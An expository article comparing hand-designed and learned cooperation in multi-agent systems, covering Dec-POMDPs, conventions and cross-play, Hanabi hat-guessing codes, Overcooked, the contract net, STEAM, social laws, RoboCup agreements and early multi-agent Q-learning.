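# Learned and hand-designed cooperation in multi-agent systems when domain knowledge is missing

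## What does it mean to design or to learn a cooperative skill?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs, called agents, that act in the same environment. When the agents share a goal, a cooperative skill is a way of acting that improves the team's result by fitting what teammates do. An expert can write the rules of cooperation, which makes a hand-designed agent (also called rule-based or heuristic), or an algorithm can train the agent's behaviour using a numerical reward or recorded play, which makes a learned agent.

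Two robots that approach each other at a narrow doorway can pass if each keeps to its own right or each keeps to its own left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they collide.

An expert can design a cooperative skill by writing down a rule such as "keep right". *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (Sato and Law, 2026) does this for robots in hallways. Its planner searches a map for the route that minimizes length plus a penalty, added at each step, that grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle on the right. This keeps robots near the right-hand wall. Two smaller rules discourage weaving and, in open areas, leave a lane free for oncoming traffic. Sato and Law took the convention from the United States and chose the relative weights of the penalties themselves. When two robots need the same stretch of corridor in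 opposite directions, a central solver decides which goes first.

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained four-legged robots in a simulator without a hand-written rule for yielding. Each robot headed for its own goal using a forward-facing depth camera and received no messages from the others. Robots that met head-on learned to yield to the right, although nothing in the training objective rewarded coordinated turns. With the same trained controller, two teams of three physical robots later passed each other on a narrow bridge. Zhang, Song and colleagues hypothesise that a regular pattern lowers the risk of collision, but this doesn't explain why the robots yielded right, since always yielding left would presumably lower the risk too. Learned habits also need not match human ones. *Socially Aware Motion Planning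 with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an earlier learned controller under which two robots in a symmetrical encounter passed on the right, while two of different sizes and speeds passed on the left.

### Policies and the team's reward

The written rule and the learned habit are both policies. A policy maps what an agent has observed to what it does, whether it was written or learned. We can therefore compare the two by testing each in the same doorway and counting the collisions.

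The usual model of the team's problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out as follows. The environment is in some state. At each step all agents choose an action at the same time, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everybody's actions. Each agent then receives an observation of its own, usually an incomplete one, and the team receives a single reward. An agent's local policy chooses its next action from the history of that agent's own actions and observations. The local policies taken together are the joint policy π, and its worth is the expected team return:

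$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t the actions of all the agents at that step, R the shared reward and T the number of steps. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The best joint policy is the one with the highest J, though finding it is intractable in the worst case. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still starts from the same model and sum.

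The history matters because a single observation can leave out information the agent needs. A robot that saw its counterpart step aside and then lost sight of it does better if it remembers that move. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

Real systems do not always fit the model neatly. For example, the robots of Zhang and colleagues have separate goals, and no term in their training refers to the group. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to include such cases by treating the average of the agents' individual rewards as the team's objective.

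### Four kinds of domain knowledge

Domain knowledge is what a designer knows in advance. *Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 1997) defines an agent as an entity with goals, actions and domain knowledge. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) breaks the inputs down further into the task, a description of the environment, the agents' abilities and goals, and a list of teammates.

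To compare design with learning, we can sort this knowledge into four kinds: how the environment works, what counts as success, how the task splits into roles, and how teammates behave. The two robot systems above used all four.

| Kind of knowledge | Sato and Law: written rule | Zhang and colleagues: learned habit |
|---|---|---|
| How the environment works | A map of fixed obstacles; the robots' size and top speed | A detailed simulator and two simplified physics models, but no map |
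| What counts as success | Short routes, keeping right and early arrival, with hand-picked weights | Hand-written losses for keeping to a target speed and avoiding collisions, among others |
| How the task splits into roles | Each robot has its own destination; a solver decides who goes first | Each robot has its own destination; practice settles who goes first |
| How the teammates behave | All robots run the same planner and broadcast their routes | All robots run the same policy and meet one another in practice |

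Learning removed the need for the map, the keep-right rule and the solver, but it still required the losses, the simulator and the other robots. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the other robots were needed by training a second policy on robots that practised alone. They put up to 96 simulated robots inside a circular fence with two exits and gave them 36 seconds to get out. With the policy trained with other robots, every robot escaped except one in the run with 96. With the policy trained alone, fewer robots escaped and more fell over.

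Domain knowledge can also replace much of the trial and error in learning. The same paper compared its method with PPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a policy is learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. Both methods had the same scenes and reward, but the paper's method also used the simplified physics models, a few equations written by a person, to calculate how changing an action would change the outcome. It reached PPO's final reward with 2% of the samples.

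Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that imitates recorded actions, needs no reward or simulator. But it needs demonstrations from somebody who can already do the task, and these are hard to get for large groups of robots. So "no domain knowledge" is always a matter of degree, and anyone assessing a claim that cooperation was learned without it should ask who wrote the reward and who the practice partners were.

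### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

If the two robots at the doorway get a reward of 1 for passing each other and 0 for colliding, they earn 1 when both keep right and also when both keep left. Keeping right and keeping left are both conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all teammates use it.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with. Two robots that practise together at the doorway will settle on a side by chance and score 1. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it was not trained with. If we pair robots from two separate training runs, the runs will have settled on different sides half the time, so the expected return falls to 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives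 nearly the same example, with robots that swerve left or right and crash in half of their encounters with strangers. If π and ρ are the joint policies from the two runs, the self-play return of the first is J(π₁, π₂) and the cross-play return is J(π₁, ρ₂). The gap between these returns is the usual measure of how poorly learned conventions work with new partners.

Written conventions can have the same gap. If one manufacturer writes "keep right" and another writes "keep left", their robots will collide every time.

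A single robot can adapt to its teammate by using a best response, which is the policy that gets the highest team return with a given fixed teammate. If the teammate always keeps left, the best response is to keep left, whatever the robot's own training favoured. But computing a best response requires knowledge of the teammate, which the robot doesn't have when they first meet.

### Two ways to define a stranger

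Researchers have framed the first meeting between agents in two ways, which differ in who the stranger may be. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes independent designers, such as firms that build self-driving cars, who can agree on a learning algorithm beforehand but cannot coordinate the agents it produces. Each designer trains an agent separately. The agents then meet once, with no data about each other and no time to adapt. This setting is called zero-shot coordination, and in the strict sense the stranger is always trained with the same algorithm.

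In ad hoc teamwork, teammates can be strangers of any origin, provided they are competent. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, had in mind a footballer who joins a pick-up game abroad without speaking the language. They call a player competent if, for every task in the domain, some team that includes it reaches a set minimum expected score. To compare two candidates, they propose drawing a team that meets this minimum, removing one member at random and letting each candidate take the empty place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. A newcomer may study its teammates during play and adjust to them.

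A small game from Hu and colleagues shows that zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork can have different answers. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. For zero-shot coordination, the best choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out without labels. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent whose possible teammates all come from self-play should instead pick at random among the other nine, for an expected return of about 0.11. Each of those teammates has settled on one of the nine, so choosing the 0.9 lever would earn the agent nothing.

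Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Treutlein and colleagues distinguish the two by aim, since ad hoc teamwork amounts to a best response to whatever partners exist, while zero-shot coordination prepares both sides to meet. The term "zero-shot coordination" has also come to be used more loosely. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) tests agents with partners from other runs of the same algorithm and from different algorithms, and calls both zero-shot coordination.

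### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two games supply much of the evidence on learned and designed cooperation. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which all win or lose together. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

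- give a hint, which costs one of eight shared tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of 0, although much of the earlier research still counted the cards played up to then.

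A game of Hanabi allows at most 29 hints, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of every card they need. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. People tend to assume that a teammate who points at a card wants it played. Some learned agents use a stranger code, in which "red" or "yellow" means that the newest card is playable. Hand-designed players also depend on shared conventions. SmartBot, a rule-based program that Bard and colleagues tested, interprets every move as if its teammates were also running SmartBot. With other teammates, it can rule out every possible value for a card it holds.

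Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified research version of Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points, and the score is the total after 400 steps. Each chef can see the whole kitchen but doesn't know what the other is about to do.

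The five kitchen layouts each have their own difficulty. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef is better placed to fill pots and the other to make deliveries. Coordination Ring is a loop, which brings back the doorway problem because the chefs can both circle clockwise or both circle anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, the chefs do better by passing onions across the counter than by carrying them round. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports its results on these five layouts.

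### Between written and learned

Few systems are entirely designed or entirely learned. Sato and Law set their penalty weights by hand, but they note that the weights could be set from data, or that a learned cost function could replace the hand-written one. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) relies more on learning. Its agents play by explicit rules, but an evolutionary algorithm searches for a sequence of rules that works well by keeping and varying the candidates that score best.

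Carroll and colleagues used behaviour cloning to fit models of human play that were partly learned and partly designed. They recorded about 16 games per layout, divided the recordings into two sets and fitted a separate model to each. Each model learned from the recordings which action to take, but people had chosen the features of the kitchen that it used as input. The models also sometimes got stuck, walking into the other chef over and over, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that made them take a random action when this happened.

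Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents for 20 billion steps of play without programming in any conventions, which puts these agents near the learned end. But the game software kept track of what earlier hints had revealed about each card, so the agents never had to learn to remember it.

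## How do experts write cooperation by hand, and what must they know?

Unlike Bard and colleagues' trained agents, some teams follow rules of cooperation that a person wrote in full. Four designs published between 1980 and 1999 each use a different method: bidding for tasks, a commitment to keep teammates informed, traffic laws, and agreements that the team makes before a match.

### Bidding for tasks: the contract net

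*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers can share work without a central controller. A computer, or node, with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement containing a brief description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, what a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements and bid on the best one. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. The winner may split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager as well.

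Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors. Acting as a manager, it announces a task for nodes that have a sensor and lie in area A. Each bid must give the bidder's position and the name and type of its sensors. A sensor node waits until just before the deadline and then bids to the nearest manager whose announcement it has received, since a short distance makes communication easier. Node 42 offers two sensors of type S and one of type T. Node 25 looks for a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and awards node 42 a contract to use the two of type S.

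If a contractor breaks down, its manager can notice and announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the nodes to reply at once with whether they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. It can then wait, or loosen the conditions if no node was eligible. New nodes can join by listening for announcements and bidding.

The contract net protocol fixes the form of the messages but not their content. For each new domain, the designer must specify what makes a node eligible, how it ranks tasks and which bids are good enough, and Smith calls this difficult. The designer also needs a good way to divide the problem, because the contract net works best when the subtasks are fairly independent. Ossowski and Omicini (2002), in *Coordination knowledge engineering*, add that the bidders must be benevolent. This is easy to ensure when one designer programs them all.

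### Commitments: joint intentions and STEAM

A contract links one node to another, but when a whole team acts together, every member also needs to know when the joint task has ended. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes what happened when a team of up to eight simulated helicopter pilots, built for military training, lacked this knowledge. The pilots at first coordinated through special-purpose plans. One plan made a scout tell the helicopters behind it when it had finished checking the position ahead.

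Such plans were enough for two or three helicopters. As the teams grew and human pilots specified harder missions, the plans failed in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one run, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. In a third, the company ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that its mission was over. The programmers first added a plan for each failure. But they had to see a failure before they could write a plan for it, new failures kept turning up, and the plans were hard to reuse in other tasks.

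Tambe replaced the plans with STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork. It builds on the theory of joint intentions, by Cohen and Levesque. In this theory, a belief is mutual if all members hold it, all know that the others hold it, and so on. A team is jointly committed to a goal under three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal.
2. They mutually know that they all want to reach it.
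3. Until they mutually know that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member keeps pursuing it. A member that privately discovers one of these things must work to make the discovery mutual.

Under the third condition, a commander that finds the fight is over must tell the company before dropping the goal and flying home. Similarly, to enter a commitment, the leader broadcasts a request, and the team starts only when every member has confirmed.

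The designer also states how each team task depends on the members' roles. For example, checking a position requires scouts as well as helicopters that wait, so if the only scout crashes, the others can work out that the task is now impossible. Finding a replacement then becomes a joint task. If nobody can take over, the company flies home instead of waiting.

Announcing every change would take a great many messages, so a STEAM agent weighs the cost of speaking against the cost of silence. Let τ be the probability that teammates do not already know a fact, C_mt the penalty if the team falls out of step because of it, and C_c the cost of a message. If ending the task in step is worth B, then speaking is worth B − C_c and silence is worth B − τC_mt. The agent therefore speaks only if

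$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c$$

Suppose sending a message means a loss of 1, and there is a 10% chance that the teammates don't know. If the penalty for staying silent when they don't know is 20, the expected loss from silence is 2, so the agent speaks. If the penalty is 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so it stays silent. STEAM itself uses rough values such as "low" and "high". In good visibility, its pilots announced enemy tanks but not that they had reached a point on the route.

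Tambe compared this with two simpler policies. A team that always communicated completed the same missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that communicated only when the penalty was high got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport mission, the second team managed with one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

All 283 of STEAM's final rules for the attack mission were reused in the transport mission. Only 110 were useful in simulated football, where the players were still poor at recognising when a teammate had failed, for instance in a pass. The general rules replaced only part of the expert's work. Each attack pilot had 1,575 rules in all, including those that encoded what human pilots had told the programmers.

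### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for rules that would make most messages unnecessary. They imagined a building with about a hundred robots, each with its own programmer. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. Every programmer obeys it, can count on the others to obey it, and otherwise plans freely.

Their robots move on an n by n grid, and two robots collide if they occupy the same cell. The first law, for robots that cannot detect each other, keeps them all moving constantly along one loop that visits every cell. They all move at the same pace, so the gaps between them never close and they cannot collide. But a robot that wants to reach the cell just behind it has to go all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 by 100 grid.

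If robots can detect neighbours one cell away, a better law is possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and ties go to robots moving along columns. An everyday rule such as giving way to the right would quickly lead to deadlock, because if four robots reached a crossing from four sides at once, each would have another on its right and all four would wait forever. Each robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block containing its destination. Inside the block it follows a prescribed pattern of movement and waiting, which has no obvious counterpart in ordinary traffic but is crucial to the proof.

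They proved that this law also prevents all collisions, and that a trip that takes t steps on an empty n-by-n grid can be made in about t + 2n steps under the law. On the 100-by-100 grid, a trip of 100 steps would take roughly 300. The result assumes that there are few robots for the size of the grid, with their number growing no faster than the square root of n.

Shoham and Teennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find useful laws, given the agents' abilities and possible goals. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Special cases are easier, but people designed the traffic laws.

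The guarantees hold only if every robot obeys, which is uncertain in the building with a hundred programmers. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when agents have different designers, some agents may find it irrational to follow a given law, and that the theory had neglected this.

### Agreements before play

Stone and Veloso (1999) studied simulated football in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*. Teammates can exchange information freely before the match and at half-time, but hardly at all during play. In the simulator, each player can send a message every 100 milliseconds but hears at most one every 200 (Stone, 1998). If the other 21 players all send as fast as they can, a player hears only 1 message in 42. A team that waited for everybody to confirm a plan might lose the ball before all the confirmations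 arrived.

The players therefore carry identical copies of what Stone and Veloso call a locker-room agreement. It defines roles, such as midfielder, and formations, which contain one role for each player and can group some roles into units with a captain. It also sets the starting formation, each player's initial role, and the conditions for changing formation. Each player checks these conditions for itself, so the team can change formation without sending messages. For recurring situations, the agreement includes set-plays, which specify when to start, what each participant does and when to return to normal play.

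Players can still disagree about the current formation, for example if one misses a change. Each can be sure only of its own role. Stone and Veloso wrote the behaviours so that a player with outdated information about its teammates could keep playing, though less well.

Stone and Veloso's simulation team reached the semi-finals at RoboCup-97, an international robot football tournament, in a league of 29 teams. It scored 67 goals and conceded 9 in six games. Real robots with the same team structure beat three other teams to win the small-robot competition, scoring 13 goals and conceding 1 (Stone and Veloso, 1998, *Task Decomposition and Dynamic Role Assignment for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*). Match scores also depend on how well the robots kick and pass, so they are weak evidence that the agreements themselves helped. They do show that a team with preplanned coordination can do well, which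 Tambe had doubted for complex domains. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a football team has a fixed number of players and regular breaks, while a helicopter company can lose its scout halfway through a mission.

The table sorts what the four designs require into the kinds of domain knowledge from the previous section.

| Design | How the environment works | What counts as success | How the task splits into roles | How teammates behave |
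|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | Which abilities and positions matter | Which bids are good enough | The subtasks; bidding settles who does them | All use the same message language and bid willingly |
| STEAM | Signs that a task has ended; the cost of a message | The team's goals and the penalty for falling out of step | Roles, and how each team task depends on them | All keep the same commitments and accept the leader's choice |
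| Traffic laws | The grid, the pace of movement and the range of detection | No collisions and reasonably short trips | Each robot has its own destinations, which the designer need not know | All obey the law |
| Locker-room agreement | Recurring situations and the limits on messages | Winning the match | Roles, formations and units; players can swap roles | All hold the same agreement |

The contract net and the traffic laws require little advance knowledge of who will do what, but all four designs assume that teammates follow the same rules.

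### One hint for four players

A code for the card game Hanabi relies even more heavily on this assumption. It comes from a puzzle in which five people each wear a red or a blue hat. Each person sees every hat but their own, and they guess their own colours aloud, one after another. Random guesses would be right 2.5 times on average. If the first person instead says "blue" after seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise, each of the others can work out their own colour from what they see. Those four are then always right and the first is right half the time, for an average of 4.5 correct guesses.

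*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) treats a hand of cards as a hat with eight possible colours. In a five-player game everybody holds four cards, so there are eight instructions. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard your first, second, third or fourth card". A fixed list of priorities determines the instruction for each hand, beginning with any 5 that is ready to play. Players can see every hand except their own, so they can work out everyone else's instruction.

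The player who gives the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a hint can concern rank or colour and can go to any of four players. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. If v₁ to v₄ are the numbers for the four hands, the hint h and the number that player i recovers from it are

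$$h \equiv v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4 \pmod 8, \qquad v_i \equiv h-\sum_{j\ne i} v_j \pmod 8$$

Suppose the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. It doesn't matter which colour. The other players then subtract what they see:

| Player on the left | Sum of the other three hands | 6 minus that sum | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
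| First | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play the first card |
| Second | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | Discard the first card |
| Third | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play the first card |
| Fourth | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | Play the third card |

One hint gives four players an instruction each, but the code can still cause mistakes. If two players each hold a playable red 2, both may receive an instruction to play it, and the second play loses the team a life. Players therefore follow an instruction to play if nobody has played a card since the hint. If one card has been played since then, they follow it only if the team has made fewer than two errors.

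In a stronger version, players use the number to narrow down what a card could be. If 16 possibilities remain, the players can divide them into eight pairs, and a hint of 7 might leave only the white 4 and the white 5. In simulations, this version reached the perfect score of 25 in 75% of games. That is only slightly worse than the result for players who cheat by looking at their own cards and then follow a simple rule. A program by Jeff Wu that also uses hat-guessing gets a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games, according to *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018).

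A small disagreement between players can break the code. If the fourth player in the example thinks the second player's number is 5 instead of 4, the subtraction gives 1, and the fourth player plays the wrong card.

### Conventions that people can follow

Cox and colleagues think people could learn the simpler version with a little practice, but many players don't want to. Will, a Hanabi player who blogs about the game, reports that even people who like conventions tend to frown on hat-guessing as "too strong" because it reduces the game to mathematics.

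One alternative is the H-group conventions, which a community of players developed to standardise what hints mean. According to MIT ESP's *Hanabi II* (2023), notes for a class that adapts some of these ideas, a team without conventions will find it hard to score more than 20. The first rule in the notes is the Good Touch Principle. A hint "touches" the cards it points out, and players try to touch only playable cards. A player who learns that a card is red can then infer that it is probably worth playing, even without knowing its rank.

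A newcomer might guess this rule, since the hint is still about the card it points to. In the hat code, by contrast, a colour hint to the third player can mean that the first player should play a card. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* compares intuitive conventions to meeting a friend at City Hall with no agreed spot, where most people would try the main entrance. But a full set of conventions includes much that people wouldn't guess. vEnhance, a player who took up the H-group system in 2020, describes doing so as learning a new game.

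SmartBot, the rule-based program in Bard and colleagues' tests, also plays without a hat code, and researchers have since tried it with human partners. It keeps a record of what all the players can know about each card, so it can play a card it has identified itself before a teammate wastes a hint on that card. But the record is reliable only if the teammates also play by SmartBot's rules.

### What written rules make possible

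None of these designs needs training data, and people can read the rules before using them. For the helicopter pilots, Tambe could name the commitment or role condition in STEAM that dealt with each of nine recorded failures. For the traffic laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz could even prove that no collision would happen in their model.

Such proofs are uncommon. Lesser and Corkill (2014), in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, argue that people who build coordination rules often exploit effects that they rarely understand deeply or explain formally. In one study they describe, two agents at first had to report their states at every step. When each agent assumed that its partner was in a likely state, they could drop much of this communication with only a slight loss in performance. A designer may not know when such a rule will stop working, even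 if they can read all of it.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) argue that written protocols are valuable when people need to diagnose communication failures. Researchers can interpret a written rule, reproduce its results and change one part at a time. A learned protocol might avoid the same failure without showing why.

In one experiment, four simulated agents search a grid of 50 by 50 cells for a hidden target, and at least two must reach it within 200 steps. Each agent keeps a probability for every cell and walks towards the most likely one. Under one written protocol, the agents broadcast their five most likely cells at every step, and receivers give more weight to confident senders. The agents succeeded in 64% of runs with this protocol, compared with 40% without messages. But in 99% of the failed runs, they had come to agree with one another without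 finding the target.

Farr and colleagues traced this to a feedback loop. An agent that is confident but wrong sways the others, which become more confident and sway their teammates in turn. They changed one rule so that an agent broadcasts only if its uncertainty has changed by a set amount since its last message. Messages fell from about 1,540 per run to 19, success rose to 73%, and false agreement fell to 6% of the failed runs. These results support their diagnosis, but they did not test a learned protocol, so it is less certain whether one would have been harder to repair.

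### How written rules fail

The same experiment shows how sensible rules can interact badly. The combination of sharing information often and trusting confident teammates left the team stuck on the wrong answer. In the simpler case of the crossing, giving way to the right works well until four robots arrive at once and deadlock.

General rules such as STEAM's reduce the number of unforeseen situations but don't eliminate them. The designer still has to list the signs that a task has ended or become impossible, and the team will miss any sign the designer left out. Farr and colleagues point to earlier work in which learned protocols adapted to adversarial pressure that protocol designers could not have anticipated.

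Teammates that follow different rules are a harder problem, because the designer may have no control over them. Ossowski and Omicini point out that one designer can program the necessary assumptions into every agent in a closed system, but can assume very little in an open one such as the internet. They suggest putting some of the rules into the environment. For example, agents could choose whether to join an auction service, but the service would enforce its rules on those that joined. This would not help in Hanabi, where a teammate can make only legal moves and still mean something different by them.

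Finally, collecting the knowledge takes effort. Tambe estimated how many special-purpose rules it would take to reproduce STEAM's selective communication. Each of the 17 team tasks in the attack mission would need two rules for starting a commitment and one for ending it, or 51 in total. Separate versions for different costs and probabilities could bring the total into the hundreds. More sophisticated coordination is not always worth this effort. Lesser and Corkill observe that complex coordination strategies beat simple ones only in limited classes of problems, so the designer also has to know which class the problem belongs to.

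Expert knowledge also changes. Military doctrine evolved while Tambe was working on the pilots, and at one point the experts asked that the company evade enemy vehicles on its route instead of flying over them. STEAM needed just one new condition for abandoning the flight plan. With that condition, the whole team responded together when any member saw enemy vehicles. The programmers still had to write the evasive manoeuvres themselves.

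## How do agents learn to cooperate without being told how?

Tambe's programmers could write rules only for failures they had seen or foreseen. Sugawara and Lesser (1993) thought it extremely difficult to anticipate all the situations in which coordination is worthwhile, so in *On-Line Learning of Coordination Plans* they let agents learn coordination rules. They studied programs that work together to diagnose faults in computer networks. When several programs send the same test packets, the duplication does no harm on fast lines, but it matters on slow lines or where every message costs money. The programs analyse traces of earlier diagnoses, look for wasted or late work, and add rules to prevent it. The method still needs a good deal of expert knowledge, including models of the network and of the other programs.

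Panait and Luke (2005) argue in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that many multi-agent problems are so complex that solving them by hand can be prohibitively difficult. A small change in one agent's behaviour can also have unpredictable effects on the whole group. But complexity makes learning harder too. If each of two agents can be in 100 states, the team can be in 10,000, and a learner may have to explore a large share of them. The difficulty of solving these problems by hand is a reason to try learning, but it doesn't show that learning will succeed where an expert fails.

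### Learning to push a block

Sen, Sekaran and Hale (1994) reported an early success with much less expert knowledge, in which two agents learned to push a block along a path without knowing anything about each other. *Learning with friends and foes* (Sekaran and Sen, 1994) describes the task. The block starts at the edge of a square field, at (40, 0), and should travel in a straight line to (60, 100). At every step, each agent chooses how hard to push and in which direction, and the block moves according to the sum of the two forces. The agents exchange no messages and have no model of the physics.

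After each push, both agents receive a reward that depends on d, the horizontal distance between the block and the path:

$$R = 50 \times 1.15^{-d}$$

The reward is 50 on the path and about 25 at a distance of 5. Each agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every push a at every position s of the block, and it chooses the push with the highest value. It then corrects that value with a rule called Q-learning:

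$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,Q(s,a) + \beta\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the block's new position, β is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Sekaran and Sen set β to 0.2 and γ to 0.1. Because γ is low, the agents give most weight to the next reward.

The starting values affect whether agents try new pushes. When Sekaran and Sen started the table at 0, any push an agent had tried looked better than the untried ones, and the agents repeated their first path for the whole run. The researchers therefore started every value at 100, more than any push can earn in the long run. Suppose an agent's first push earns 25 and all the values at the new position are still 100. The bracket is then 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 35, and the value of the push falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 35 = 87. The untried pushes are still at 100, so the agent tries one of those next time.

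In 100 runs with different random seeds, the agents rarely reached the goal in the first few trials. By about 400 trials, they reached it consistently in every run. They had learned complementary policies, pushing at different angles so that their combined force pointed along the path. Two learning agents needed fewer trials than one alone because together they kept the block in a smaller part of the field and had fewer values to learn.

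The same rule worked to some extent when the agents had different goals. An agent with a maximum force of 10 still got the block to its own goal, but this took 115 trials against an opponent with a maximum force of 3 and 268 against one with a maximum of 5. Sekaran and Sen saw an advantage in using one learning rule for both friends and opponents, since an agent doesn't have to work out whether the others' information is truthful or up to date. Sen, Sekaran and Hale claimed that reinforcement learning can also achieve coordination in domains with noisy communication channels and other random effects, which make other coordination schemes hard to apply.

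An agent that receives no messages can't be misled by garbled ones, but the block follows exact physics, so the experiment provides little evidence about random effects. The designers also made the task easier than it sounds by drawing the path themselves, rewarding the agents after every push for staying close to it, and letting them push forwards or sideways but never backwards. By contrast, agents in the box-pushing task in *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Ji, 2024) can push from opposite sides. Their forces tend to cancel out while they explore, so the box hardly moves and training is inefficient.

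In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) built small games to examine whether agents that stop changing their behaviour have found a good way to cooperate. They note that Sen, Sekaran and Hale demonstrated convergence without considering this question.

### A moving target

The block-pushing agents are independent learners: each applies Q-learning to its own actions and ignores the other agents. For a single agent, Q-learning reaches the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls slowly enough. This guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. But a teammate that is also learning changes its behaviour, which changes the rewards an agent can expect from its own actions.

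Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how learning to cooperate can go wrong. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward shown in the table for that pair of actions.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has no states, so the learning rule shrinks to

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,\bigl(r - Q(a)\bigr)$$

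where r is the reward and λ the learning rate. The agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The temperature T starts high, which makes their choices nearly random, and then falls, so that they increasingly choose the action with the highest value.

At first, then, B faces a partner that picks each action about a third of the time. B's average rewards are:

- B1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
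- B2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- B3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7

A's average rewards are −6.3 for A1, −7.7 for A2 and 3.7 for A3. Both agents gradually move to their third action, which never brings a negative reward, and earn 5. While A keeps choosing A3, B discovers that B2 earns 6 and switches. A then discovers that A2 earns 7 and switches too. They stay with these actions. To earn 11, both would have to switch to their first action at once, because an agent that switches alone brings the team −30.

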